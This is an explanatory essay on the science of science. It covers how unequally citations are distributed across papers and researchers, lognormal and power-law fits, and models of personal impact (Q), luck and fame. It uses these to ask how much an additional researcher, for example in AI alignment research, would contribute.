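# How much the average researcher adds: evidence from the study of science, and what it implies for AI alignment

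## Average, typical and marginal contributions to a field

The study of science, also called metascience, scientometrics or the science of science, examines research itself, mostly through large databases of papers, authors and citations. Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who argue about how fast alignment research should grow have borrowed the finding that most papers attract little notice and a few attract a great deal. They disagree about whether one more person should join the field if most research adds little. The finding alone cannot settle this, because it describes existing research rather than what a new researcher would add.

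### Four ways to measure a contribution

Suppose the ten researchers in a field contribute 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 and 80, in some unit of value that everyone accepts. The *mean contribution* is the total, 100, divided by the number of researchers, which gives 10. The *median contribution* is the one in the middle of the ranking. With ten researchers, the middle falls between the fifth and sixth, who contributed 1 each, so the median is 1. Eight of the ten researchers fall below the mean. The average researcher in this field can therefore be said to contribute 10 even though the typical researcher contributes 1.

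A person's *counterfactual contribution* is what would be missing, or would arrive later, had that person not done the work. The top researcher's is 80 only if nobody else would have made the discovery. Suppose the second-ranked researcher would have made it instead, dropping a project worth 12 to do so. Without the top researcher, the field then produces 88, a loss of 12. Or suppose a rival would have made the discovery two years later, and it yields 4 a year over a fixed period of twenty years. Then the loss is two years of use, or 8.

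Counterfactual contributions can also be larger than the ranking suggests. Suppose one of the researchers at zero built an instrument that the discovery worth 80 depended on, and nobody else could have built it. Without either one of them, the field would lose the 80. Each therefore has a counterfactual contribution of 80 in a field whose whole output is 100, so these figures are not shares of the output and can add up to more than the total.

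The *marginal contribution* is the change in a field's total value when one more researcher joins. The ten figures don't determine it, because they are consistent with each of the following cases. If success is largely luck and good problems are plentiful, an eleventh researcher's output is another draw from the same distribution, with an expected value of 10 and a most likely value of 0. If the most able people joined first, the newcomer will probably contribute about as much as those at the bottom of the list. If the field has only ten funded posts, the newcomer displaces someone, and the total may not change. If the newcomer writes software that makes everyone else 10 percent more productive, the total rises by 10, even though the newcomer's own entry in the list is 0.

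### What a citation count records

Nobody has the unit of value that the example assumes. Research quality is unobservable, which Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, calls the fundamental problem of the subject. Researchers instead use indicators, which Traag defines as variables that quality causally affects, though other things may affect them too. The usual indicator is a paper's citation count, the number of later papers in some database that list it in their references.

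Raw citation counts do not compare well across fields. *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024) attributes this to citation density, the average number of citations per publication, which varies a good deal between fields. Counts also depend on age. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) points out that a paper from 2010 may have a greater impact than one from 2005 but fewer citations, because it has had five fewer years to collect them. The common remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 12 citations where the average is 3 then scores 4, while a paper with 30 where the average is 10 scores 3.

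This remedy cannot show how much one more researcher adds. It relies on the assumption, stated by Traag, that quality does not depend on field or year, so every field averages 1 by construction, even if one decade is far more productive than another. Normalised counts can rank papers within a field and show how unequal they are, but they contain no information about the field's total value, on which both the mean and the marginal contribution depend. Adding up raw citations does not solve the problem, because the reference lists in an eleventh researcher's papers raise the field's citation count even if nobody learns anything. Traag raises the same difficulty for whole countries, where higher output may increase national citation figures without any gain in quality.

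Traag reports that the correlation between citations and peer review ranges from as low as 0.3 for single papers to as high as 0.97 for whole universities. The high figures are largely due to size, since a large university has more highly rated papers and more highly cited ones. Two reviewers of the same paper agree with each other about as poorly as reviewers agree with citation counts. Traag also describes a 1991 study of how publicity affects citations, which used three months when the *New York Times* selected papers to cover but did not appear. By comparing those papers with ones that did get coverage, the researchers estimated that publicity increased citations by 73 percent.

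### What the count misses

Some citations are not even evidence that the citing author opened the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, examined misprints in references to twelve famous papers, nearly all in physics journals. One paper had 4,301 citations by late 2002, of which 196 had an error in the volume, page or year. Only 45 of these errors were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors seldom make the same misprint independently, so the repeats suggest copying from other papers' reference lists. If the 45 people who introduced these errors consulted the original and the rest copied, about 23 percent of citers consulted it. A fuller calculation that allows for new errors made while copying gives 22 percent. Across the twelve papers, the share ranged from 11 to 58 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that someone who copies a reference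 may still have read the paper, and the method works only for famous papers because others do not collect enough misprints.

Asking the citing authors is more direct. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) had 9,380 of them rate how much particular references had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). Of 17,154 references, 54 percent scored 1 or 2. Consistent with this, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) concluded from a review of 41 studies, *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, that authors cite for scientific and non-scientific reasons and that only a small percentage of citations are influential.

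The survey suggests that citation counts understate the influence of famous papers relative to lightly cited ones, even though people cite famous papers out of habit. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate that a citation to a paper with one citation has a 6.2 percent chance of marking a major influence, and a citation to a paper with 1,000 has a 15.6 percent chance. On those figures, the second paper has been a major influence about 2,500 times as often as the first, with only 1,000 times the citations. Some of that gap comes from status. In an experiment inside the survey, respondents who saw the citation counts thought less of lightly cited papers than respondents who did not see them.

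Papers also influence later work that doesn't cite them. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for phrases that clearly refer to one discovery, and counted the papers that use the phrase but don't cite the founding paper, the one that introduced the idea. Over 343 topics, founding papers had on average 0.98 of these hidden citations for every explicit one. The 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8, though Meng and colleagues treat their figures for single papers as provisional because the method works on topics. Founding papers already averaged 434 explicit citations, against 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection, so counting these hidden citations would make the distribution of credit more unequal.

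That does not show that obscure work lacks uncited influence. This method can detect a paper's influence only if the paper has its own catchphrase, and ordinary papers rarely get one. The critics MacRoberts and MacRoberts described how modest work drops out of the record. If a paper builds on ten others and later authors cite only that paper, the ten go uncounted even though everyone still relies on them. A review of this dispute on the blog Nintil includes the guess that unacknowledged influence is even more concentrated than acknowledged influence, but notes that this would have to be tested.

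A harmful paper collects citations like any other. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. According to Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, their paper gathered 642 citations in the twelve years before its full retraction in 2010 and 867 in the twelve years after, and a citation-classifying service marked only 8 of them as contradicting it. Meanwhile, *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* reports that MMR vaccination in one UK cohort fell from 93 to 87 percent. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* links a steep rise in measles in 2013 to adolescents who had missed the vaccine during the scare. In the field of ten, changing one of the zeros to −30 lowers the total to 70 and the mean to 7 but leaves the median at 1,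 and that researcher may well look like a second star in the citation record.

Wakefield's paper is an extreme case, because retraction usually reduces a paper's citations. Kühberger and colleagues compared about 3,000 retracted papers with matched controls and found a reduction of about 60 percent. Citations fall less, if at all, when a finding merely fails to replicate. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) found that nonreplicable papers in leading psychology, economics and general journals were still cited more than replicable ones after the failure became public, and that only 12 percent of later citations mentioned the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) did find a decline, but it averaged only 14 percent across 228 papers.

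Some research work contributes to a field without producing a paper. Traag gives the example of someone who maintains critical infrastructure and publishes nothing, but has a large indirect effect on what colleagues publish. Teaching also contributes indirectly, but counting it may not raise estimates of the typical researcher's contribution. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole, whose 1972 argument Nintil sets out at length, observed that 80 percent of American Nobel laureates took their doctorates at nine universities. If leading scientists mostly train the next leading scientists, counting teaching would again favour those at the top of the ranking, while counting work on tools might not.

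### Three claims that sound alike

People in this debate often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three: most papers have little effect, most researchers are dispensable, and an additional researcher is not worth having.

The claim that most papers have little effect is about the median paper and the shape of the distribution around it. Evidence on this comes from citation counts, which have all the faults described above, and from surveys of citing authors, attempts to trace medicines and patents back to the research behind them, and audits of how much research is unusable. Correcting the faults in citation counts would not obviously make the typical paper look more influential, because the survey of citing authors and the search for hidden citations both suggest that raw counts understate the lead of the most cited work.

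Whether most researchers are dispensable depends on what their field would have achieved without them, which no ranking of papers can establish. The relevant evidence is what important papers draw on, how often someone else was ready to make the same discovery, and what happened to fields that lost people. The first is at issue in the dispute over the Ortega hypothesis, which holds that scientific advance depends substantially on many average scientists. The Coles argued that little-cited scientists have many "functional equivalents", meaning that their tasks may be necessary but plenty of others could perform them. This argument covers the loss of one person at a time. If three technicians can each run a field's only telescope, the field loses nothing when one of them leaves, but it loses everything the telescope makes possible when all three do. Anyone proposing to shrink a field substantially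 therefore has to show that the people removed are dispensable as a group, which is much harder than showing that each is dispensable individually.

Whether an additional researcher is worth having depends on whether their marginal contribution exceeds what is given up to employ them: a salary, supervisors' time, and whatever the person would otherwise have done. Suppose that what is given up is worth 3 in the units of the example, and that newcomers do as well as the existing ten. Seven in ten newcomers then contribute less than is given up for them, but hiring ten still yields 100 in return for 30. A low median is therefore not an argument against growth unless there is also evidence that newcomers do worse than their predecessors. Such evidence has to come from fields that grew or shrank, and from estimates of how returns change with size.

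As Nintil recounts, Cole and Meyer (1985) followed assistant professors that American physics departments hired between 1963 and 1975, a period in which hiring grew and then shrank. Of those who started in 1963 to 1965, 45 percent received no citations over eleven years. Yet the share of each cohort that earned citations hardly changed as hiring rose and fell, and Cole and Meyer withdrew the 1972 suggestion that physics could shrink without slowing down. Nintil accepts the data but doubts that they settle the matter. Most of the added physicists still had no great impact, and if a department could predict which ones would, it could avoid hiring the rest.

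## How unequally citations are shared

### Papers per author

Before citations could be counted in bulk, people studied scientific productivity by counting papers. In 1926 Alfred Lotka did this using sources that included a 1910 book of historical tables of physics, whose compiler had listed the physicists he considered important. Lotka found, as Nintil recounts, that the number of authors with n publications falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one publication, 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If nobody in such a field publishes more than 100 papers and every paper has a single author, 61 percent of authors publish only once, while the 6 percent with ten or more papers write 45 percent of the literature.

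In 1957, William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, studied a more select group, the research staff of large American laboratories such as Brookhaven. Even there, most people published little and a few published a great deal. Shockley described their output with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. Each equal step along that curve multiplies output by the same factor rather than adding the same amount.

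In a more recent count, also reported by Nintil, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found about 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. Only 1 percent of them published in every one of those years, but that 1 percent accounts for 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. On these figures, a paper from this group was about ten times as likely to pass 1,000 citations as a paper by other scientists.

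The 87 percent figure doesn't show that 150,000 people did 87 percent of the important work. Most papers have several authors, so the figure can include papers whose other authors never published again. Someone who runs a laboratory may also be listed on its papers every year, even if others did the experiments. The group also leaves out anyone who started in 1997 or retired in 2010, however good they were.

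### Citations per paper

In 1965 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price used an early edition of the Science Citation Index to study how citations are distributed, as Lotka had done for papers. According to Traag, Price found that citations approximately follow a *power law*, in which the number of papers with x citations is proportional to 1 divided by x raised to a fixed exponent. Price put the exponent between 2.5 and 3. With an exponent of 3, papers with 200 citations are an eighth as common as papers with 100, and papers with 400 are an eighth as common as papers with 200. Only 1 percent of the papers that received any citations in a given year received six or more.

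The physicist Sidney Redner made the first very large count of citations. In *How Popular is Your Paper?*, Redner (1998) followed 783,339 papers from 1981 until June 1997. They received 6.7 million citations, an average of 8.6 each, but 47 percent received none and 81 percent received ten or fewer. Only 64 papers had more than 1,000, and the most cited had 8,907.

The share of papers without citations varies too much by field, and by what counts as a paper, for any single figure to be useful. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, counted the citations that articles from 1999 received over ten years. About two-thirds of the articles in petroleum and aerospace engineering had none, while almost every article in the behavioural sciences had at least one. Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2014), in *Universality of citation distributions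 for academic institutions and journals*, found that between 25 and 80 percent of items in a group of elite journals were uncited, mostly because the count included news, letters and editorials. Among research articles and reviews, the figure was usually 2 to 10 percent.

Fields differ widely in how many citations their articles get, not only in how many articles get none. Thelwall and Wilson (2014), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, counted the citations that articles from late 2004 in twenty subjects had received by May 2014. Three-quarters of the biochemistry articles had at least eight, so a biochemistry article with five was in the bottom quarter. In history, one article in six had at least five, and in the visual and performing arts, one in 28 did.

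Citations have also become less concentrated over the past century, at least among papers. Traag cites a study in which about 70 percent of articles from the 1920s had no citations within five years, compared with 10 to 30 percent of those from the 2000s, with the humanities as the exception. The share of papers needed to account for 80 percent of all citations rose from a few percent to between 25 and 30 percent before the Second World War, stayed around that level for decades, and has risen further in recent years. Citations may not be spreading out among people, though, because a small number of authors could be writing a growing share of the papers.

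### One curve for many fields

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, argued that citations follow the same pattern of inequality across fields once differences in average citations are removed. They took papers from 14 fields, mostly published in 1999, and divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Before this step, a paper with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. Afterwards, the distributions for all 14 fields fell on nearly the same curve, a lognormal with a sigma squared of about 1.3. Sigma is the spread of the logarithm of citations, so a larger sigma means more inequality.

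With a sigma squared of 1.3, sigma is 1.14, so a paper one sigma above the middle of the ranking has about three times as many citations as the middle paper, and a paper two sigmas above has about ten times as many. When each field was fitted separately, sigma squared ranged from 1.0 in microbiology and agricultural economics to 1.8 in anesthesiology, but the estimates were uncertain enough that most fields could share the same value. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (Golosovsky, 2020) lists several later studies of journals and institutions, nearly all of which found a sigma between 1 and 1.2.

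Radicchi and colleagues left out papers with no citations, and fields look less alike when those papers are included. Waltman and colleagues repeated the test on 184 fields with the uncited papers included. They identified the top 10 percent of papers overall, by normalised citations, and checked whether these made up about 10 percent of each field. The share was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7 percent in crystallography to 14 percent in the part of materials science that deals with paper and wood. Without the uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields were below 9 or above 11 percent, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

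Leaving out uncited papers raises a field's average, as in aerospace engineering. Radicchi and colleagues, who left them out, gave an average of 5.65 citations, so a paper with 20 had about 3.5 times the average. Waltman and colleagues gave an average of 1.99, largely because they included the many papers with no citations, so the same paper had about ten times the average. The single curve therefore describes cited papers fairly well. Fields differ mainly in how many of their papers are never cited, and engineering and parts of the social sciences are more unequal than the curve implies.

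The results also depend on how long citations are counted. Waltman and colleagues found that fields differed much more when they counted citations over three years instead of ten. Golosovsky followed physics papers from 1984 for 25 years and found that the normalised curves coincided for the first six years and drifted apart later. These results can be reconciled because they concern different parts of the distribution. A short count distorts the lower part, since many papers in slowly cited fields have no citations yet, whereas the drift in physics was mostly among the most cited papers.

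### The disputed tail

Researchers have disputed for decades whether the citation counts of those papers follow a lognormal distribution or a power law. Very high counts are rare under both, but much rarer under a lognormal. The two are hard to tell apart over most of the range, and researchers who fit them to the same kind of data have reached different conclusions.

In Redner's 1998 study, no single function described the whole range of citation counts. But when Redner ranked the papers and plotted citations against rank on logarithmic scales, the top 12,000 fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 3. A later study of 353,268 physics papers, *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, found that the distribution of citations fell off faster than a power law. In *Characterizing and Modeling Citation Dynamics*, Eom and Fortunato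 (2011) found that a shifted power law, which adds a constant to the citation count before raising it to the exponent, fit papers from the American Physical Society's journals better than a lognormal or a simple power law.

Thelwall and Wilson made the same comparison in their twenty subjects, one year at a time, using only articles with at least one citation. The simple power law was never the best fit. The shifted version fit clearly better than the lognormal in nine subjects and clearly worse in three, and the remaining eight were too close to call. So a simple power law describes a typical field's papers poorly, even if it describes the most successful ones quite well. Traag thinks the lognormal is the most reasonable assumption and that heavier tails mostly come from mixing papers of different kinds, since a mixture of several lognormals can look like a power law at the top.

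Mixing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the tail is heavier than either curve predicts even within a single discipline. In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) examined 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s, which averaged 24 citations each by 2008. The lognormal fit the data up to 400 citations, a range that covers 99.7 percent of the papers. A power law with an exponent of 3.15 fit up to about 1,000. The 190 papers above that, fewer than one in 2,000, are what Golosovsky and Solomon call runaways, with more citations than either curve predicts.

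Most papers stop collecting citations after 15 to 20 years, but runaways keep collecting them. Golosovsky and Solomon picked out the 89 physics papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, one had 40 citations and another, which introduced a method for modelling metals, had 2,254. The 190 runaways hold at least 2 percent of all the citations in the collection, since each has more than 1,000. The next section considers whether luck, quality or fame produces such differences.

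### What share the top papers hold

The lognormal curve can be used to quantify statements such as "a few papers get most of the citations". The shares in this part are calculated from the curve, not measured directly.

Let c be a paper's citation count, normalised so that the mean is 1. If the logarithm of c follows a bell curve with centre mu and spread sigma, the mean of c is exp(mu + sigma²/2), so mu must be −sigma²/2. The median of c is exp(mu). When sigma² is 1.3, the median is exp(−0.65), or 0.52, so the middle paper has about half the mean number of citations.

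To find the share held by the top papers, count each paper in proportion to its citations. This moves the bell curve to the right by sigma times its own spread and leaves its width unchanged. Let z be the number of spreads above the centre at which the top fraction p begins on the original curve. On the shifted curve, the same point is only z − sigma above the centre. The top fraction's share of citations is the area beyond that point, or

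share of the top p = Φ(sigma − z),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the top 1 percent, z is 2.33 and the share is Φ(−1.19), or 12 percent. For the top 10 percent, z is 1.28 and the share is 44 percent. The bottom half holds Φ(−sigma), or 13 percent.

| Distribution of citations | Top 1% | Top 10% | Bottom half | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, sigma² = 1.3 | 12% | 44% | 13% | 0.52 |
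| Lognormal, sigma² = 1.0 | 9% | 39% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Lognormal, sigma² = 1.8 | 16% | 52% | 9% | 0.41 |
| Lognormal, sigma² = 1.3, plus 20% uncited papers | 14% | 50% | 7% | 0.45 |
| Pure power law, exponent 3 | 10% | 32% | 29% | 0.71 |

The fourth row is probably closest to a typical modern field, because the curve covers only papers with citations. On that row's assumptions, the most-cited 31 percent of papers receive 80 percent of citations, close to the 25 to 30 percent in the historical study that Traag cites. At 42 universities and research institutes, Chatterjee and colleagues found that the top 25 percent of papers held about 75 percent of citations. On the fourth row's assumptions, they would hold 74 percent.

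The curve also fits when papers are grouped by average citations instead of by a percentage chosen in advance. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (Rodríguez Navarro and Brito, 2018) describes many studies that split papers at the average number of citations, then split those above it at their own average. About 70 percent of papers fall in the lowest group, 21 percent in the middle and 9 percent at the top. The lognormal with a sigma squared of 1.3 gives 72, 20 and 8 percent.

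Under the power law in the last row, the top 1 percent of papers hold a smaller share of citations than under the lognormal, despite the power law's heavier tail. This is because a pure power law has a minimum value, and half of all papers lie between the minimum and 1.4 times the minimum. The heavier tail matters only much further up, where the top 0.01 percent of papers hold 1 percent of citations under the power law and 0.5 percent under the lognormal. The long dispute over the tail therefore makes little difference to how much ordinary papers contribute to the total, provided that contribution is measured in citations.

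Raw citation counts look more unequal than any row of the table. Redner's ranking implies that the top 1 percent of papers from 1981 held about 23 percent of the citations. But that collection pools every field, and biochemists cite much more than engineers do. Part of the inequality therefore comes from differences in the length of reference lists, which don't show that most researchers in a field contribute little.

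### From citations to value

These figures are all shares of citations, but the argument about how much ordinary researchers add is about value. People usually connect the two by assuming, without saying so, that a paper with ten times the citations is worth ten times as much, though nothing in the data requires this.

Suppose instead that value grows as the square of citations, so that a paper with ten times the citations has a hundred times the value. Squaring a quantity doubles its logarithm, so sigma doubles from 1.14 to 2.28, and the same formula gives the shares. If value grows as the square root of citations, sigma halves. No study has measured the figures below, which are a sensitivity test calculated for cited papers with a sigma squared of 1.3.

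| If value grows as | Top 1% | Top 10% | Bottom half | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of citations | 4% | 24% | 28% | 0.85 |
| citations | 12% | 44% | 13% | 0.52 |
| citations to the power 1.13 | 15% | 50% | 10% | 0.43 |
| the square of citations | 48% | 84% | 1% | 0.07 |

The same citation data are compatible with the bottom half contributing more than a quarter of a field's value (first row) or about a hundredth (last row). Whether ordinary papers add almost nothing therefore depends on how value rises with citations. Anyone who believes they add almost nothing has to defend a view about that relationship, which further work on citation distributions can't establish.

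The 1.13 in the third row comes closest to being based on evidence. In the survey of citing authors described earlier, a paper with 1,000 citations had been a major influence about 2,500 times as often as a paper with one, and an exponent of 1.13 produces that ratio. This would make value only slightly more concentrated than citations. But the survey measured influence on authors' choices rather than what their field gained, and some of the difference in influence came from status. Some major influences may also be worth far more than others, so counting a paper that shaped a vaccine the same as one that shaped a footnote would understate the gap in value.

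Value may also not be a simple power of citations. Perhaps every competent paper has some fixed value, because it records a measurement that somebody can look up or a dead end that others needn't explore. If half of a field's value were split equally among all papers and the other half in proportion to citations, the least cited half of papers would hold 31 percent of the total and the most cited 1 percent would hold 6 percent. Or perhaps much of a paper's value is unrelated to its citations. Value could then be more unequal than citations without the most cited papers holding a larger share of it. For example, if value equals citations multiplied by an independent lognormal factor with a sigma squared of 1.3, the most valuable 1 percent of papers would hold 24 percent of the value, while the most cited 1 percent would still hold only 12 percent. Many of the most valuable papers would rank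 well below the top by citations.

The shape of the tail hardly affects shares of citations, but it matters if a paper's value rises steeply with its citations. If value grows as the square of citations, the top paper in a collection of a million holds about 0.4 percent of all value on the lognormal and about 7 percent on the power law with an exponent of 3. On that power law, the top 1 percent of papers hold about 68 percent of all value, and the average value of a paper keeps rising as the collection grows, because more extreme papers turn up. Anyone who thinks that a handful of discoveries are worth more than everything else combined therefore needs to know about the runaways, the papers that both curves describe worst.

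Rodríguez Navarro and Brito draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. Because one lognormal covers both the top 1 percent of papers and the other 99, they argue that the leading papers are not a separate population and that "in research all papers count, although some count more than others". The distribution is continuous, at least until the runaways, but that doesn't show that all papers count. Incomes in a city might follow one smooth curve even if the richest residents owed nothing to the poorest. One would expect a smooth curve whether great papers grow out of ordinary ones or each paper is an independent draw from the same distribution.

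## How much of the inequality is skill, and whether it can be predicted

A newcomer's expected contribution depends on why contributions are so unequal. In the field of ten researchers described earlier, it is the mean of 10 if luck alone explains the differences, but far less if the most able people joined first. Hiring committees can pick the most able first only if differences in skill are lasting and visible in advance. If skill varies but nobody can recognise it beforehand, the best estimate for the next candidate is still close to the mean.

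Fame is another possible cause. If people cite famous authors because they are famous, citations are more unequal than the contributions behind them.

### Citations that attract citations

In 1976 Price proposed that papers gain citations in proportion to the citations they already have, which is called *cumulative advantage*. As Traag describes the model, papers appear one at a time and each cites a fixed number of earlier ones. An earlier paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to its current count plus a constant, which gives uncited papers a chance too. When each new paper cites one earlier paper, the citation counts of the most cited papers follow a power law with an exponent of 3, close to what Price had found in real data, even though no paper in the model is better than any other.

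Chance alone can give two equal papers very different citation counts. Suppose they are the only papers in a field and the constant is 1. Each is equally likely to get the first citation, and whichever gets it is then twice as likely as the other to get the next. After 100 citations, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, so there is a 22 percent chance that one paper has at least 90. If each citation were a separate coin toss, a split that lopsided would practically never happen. The copied misprints described earlier suggest how this process could work in practice. The more reference lists a paper is on, the more often people who copy from those lists will cite it.

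It is hard to show that a paper's existing citations cause it to gain new ones. Suppose one paper attracts 2 citations a year and another 20, only because more people need the second one. After five years they have 10 and 100 citations, and in the sixth year they gain 2 and 20. New citations are proportional to old ones, as in Price's model, even though the old ones had no effect. Traag therefore cautions against treating this correlation as evidence of cumulative advantage.

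*Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) combines the two explanations. In its model, a paper's rate of new citations is proportional to its existing citations, to a factor that declines with age, and to a constant, lambda, that differs between papers. Traag shows that a paper's eventual total is then proportional to exp(lambda) − 1, so a paper with a lambda of 3 ends up with about three times as many citations as a paper with a lambda of 2. In this model, cumulative advantage magnifies differences between papers but does not create them. Lambda is not necessarily a measure of quality, since a fashionable topic or a famous author could also raise it.

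Lambda is also hard to estimate early on. Wang, Song and Barabási note that papers with exceptional long-term impact appear to be the hardest to recognise from their early citations. Critics found that the model predicted citations less accurately than the simple assumption that a paper's total would stay the same between its fifth and thirtieth years. The model's creators replied that a different fitting procedure would prevent such errors.

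### A personal factor and a random draw

If some papers have more lasting appeal than others, the same people may keep writing them. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years. It measured each paper by its citations after ten years.

A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other they published. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of starting, but this reflects when they publish most rather than when they do their best work. The pattern stayed the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's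 papers.

Random timing within a career is compatible with large differences between careers. If everyone drew from the same distribution, physicists would differ only in how many draws they made. In the data, however, physicists whose other papers had many citations also tended to have a more successful top paper. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that

citations after ten years = Q × p,

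where Q is a personal factor that stays constant throughout a career, and p is a random draw, made afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

A scientist's estimated Q is the geometric mean of their papers' citations divided by the geometric mean of p, which is 2.5 for these physicists (its logarithm is 0.92). Suppose scientist A has five papers with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 citations, and scientist B has five with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 500. A's geometric mean is 10, which gives a Q of 4.0. B's is 5.3, which gives a Q of 2.1. B has 508 citations in total and A has 87, but A's Q is nearly twice as high because a single hit raises the geometric mean much less than it raises the total. If these estimates were exact, A's next paper would have a 68 percent chance of getting more citations than B's, but five papers are too few for an exact estimate.

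Luck varies much more than Q does. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so differences between people account for about 18 percent of the variation between papers. If both are lognormally distributed, as the model assumes, a physicist at the 90th percentile of Q can expect 3.2 times as many citations per paper as one at the 10th, while a paper at the 90th percentile has about 15 times as many citations as one at the 10th. The physicist at the 10th percentile can expect about half the mean number of citations per paper.

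The gap is wider over whole careers because physicists also differ in how much they publish, and those with a high Q publish somewhat more. A physicist at the 10th percentile of Q multiplied by number of papers can expect about a quarter of the mean career total. That gap is large, but much less extreme than the ranking of papers would suggest.

Scientists with a high Q gain the most from publishing more. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that someone with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect their best one to get 30 citations, while someone with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect their best to get 250. If both doubled their output, the expected citations of the best paper would rise by 7 for the low-Q scientist and by more than 50 for the high-Q scientist.

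### How stable Q is, and what it measures

Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q twice for each of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, once from the earlier half of the career and once from the later half. For 95 percent of the physicists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations, the number of papers or the citation count of the most-cited paper.

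An estimate of Q from a short record is much less informative. The published variances imply that only 18 percent of the variation between estimates based on one paper reflects real differences in Q, compared with 53 percent for five papers and 82 percent for 20. Even forecasts based on 20 papers can be wrong. Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict their *h-index*, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. By the time these physicists had written 40 papers, 71 percent were within two standard deviations of the prediction. If the model fully described careers, about 95 percent would have been.

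*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) suggests that a constant Q might be too simple. In its model, a person's level rises for a limited period and then falls back. This is compatible with the random timing of top papers, because the streak, and with it the best paper, can come at any point in a career. But it makes a past record a less reliable guide, since a selector cannot tell whether a run of successes will continue.

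The model also seems to apply outside science. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found that it reproduced people's career impact across several creative fields, and that each work in a person's career was equally likely to be their most successful.

None of this shows that Q is skill. Dashun Wang, one of the model's creators, told Kellogg Insight in 2016 that a high Q means being good at turning a topic into a paper that attracts attention, which does not necessarily make someone a better researcher (*Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner*). Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a person's institution, education or field.

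The inequality could even reflect early luck. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Citations in the first round were random. In later rounds, authors copied 90 percent of their citations from the previous round, favoring scientists who already had many. The other 10 percent were self-citations. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The chance of this would have been about 0.2 percent if every paper's citations had been drawn from the same distribution. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the curves they used to reject the luck-only model. With the curve corrected, the Q model still fits better, but by a smaller margin.

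Simkin's simulation shows that these patterns can arise without talent, but it doesn't rule talent out. In Simkin's own check on prizewinners, only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading prize in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. But that is 27 percent, compared with 0.93 percent of mathematicians in general, so citations do track something that expert judges value. If early luck explained most of Q, a newcomer would have the same prospects as everyone else had at the start.

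### How much fame adds

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term *Matthew effect* for a form of cumulative advantage in which already recognised scientists receive more credit for work of the same quality. Measuring it requires a case where a scientist's fame changes but the work does not. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) used appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that gives leading biomedical researchers large budgets and the right to add its name to their affiliation. An appointment can bring attention to a paper already in print without changing the paper's quality.

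Azoulay and colleagues took 3,636 papers that investigators had published before their appointment and matched each with a paper by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The paired papers came from the same journal and year, had similar numbers of authors, had the scientist in the same position on the author list, and had gathered citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues then compared the papers' citations over the following ten years, excluding self-citations.

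Across all the pairs, the investigators' papers gained slightly more citations in the year after the appointment, but the difference then faded. Papers published the year before the appointment clearly gained, with about three extra citations in the following year and 24 over ten years, compared with an average of 68 for their matches. That increase would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Papers published two years before gained nothing, and older ones showed little consistent gain.

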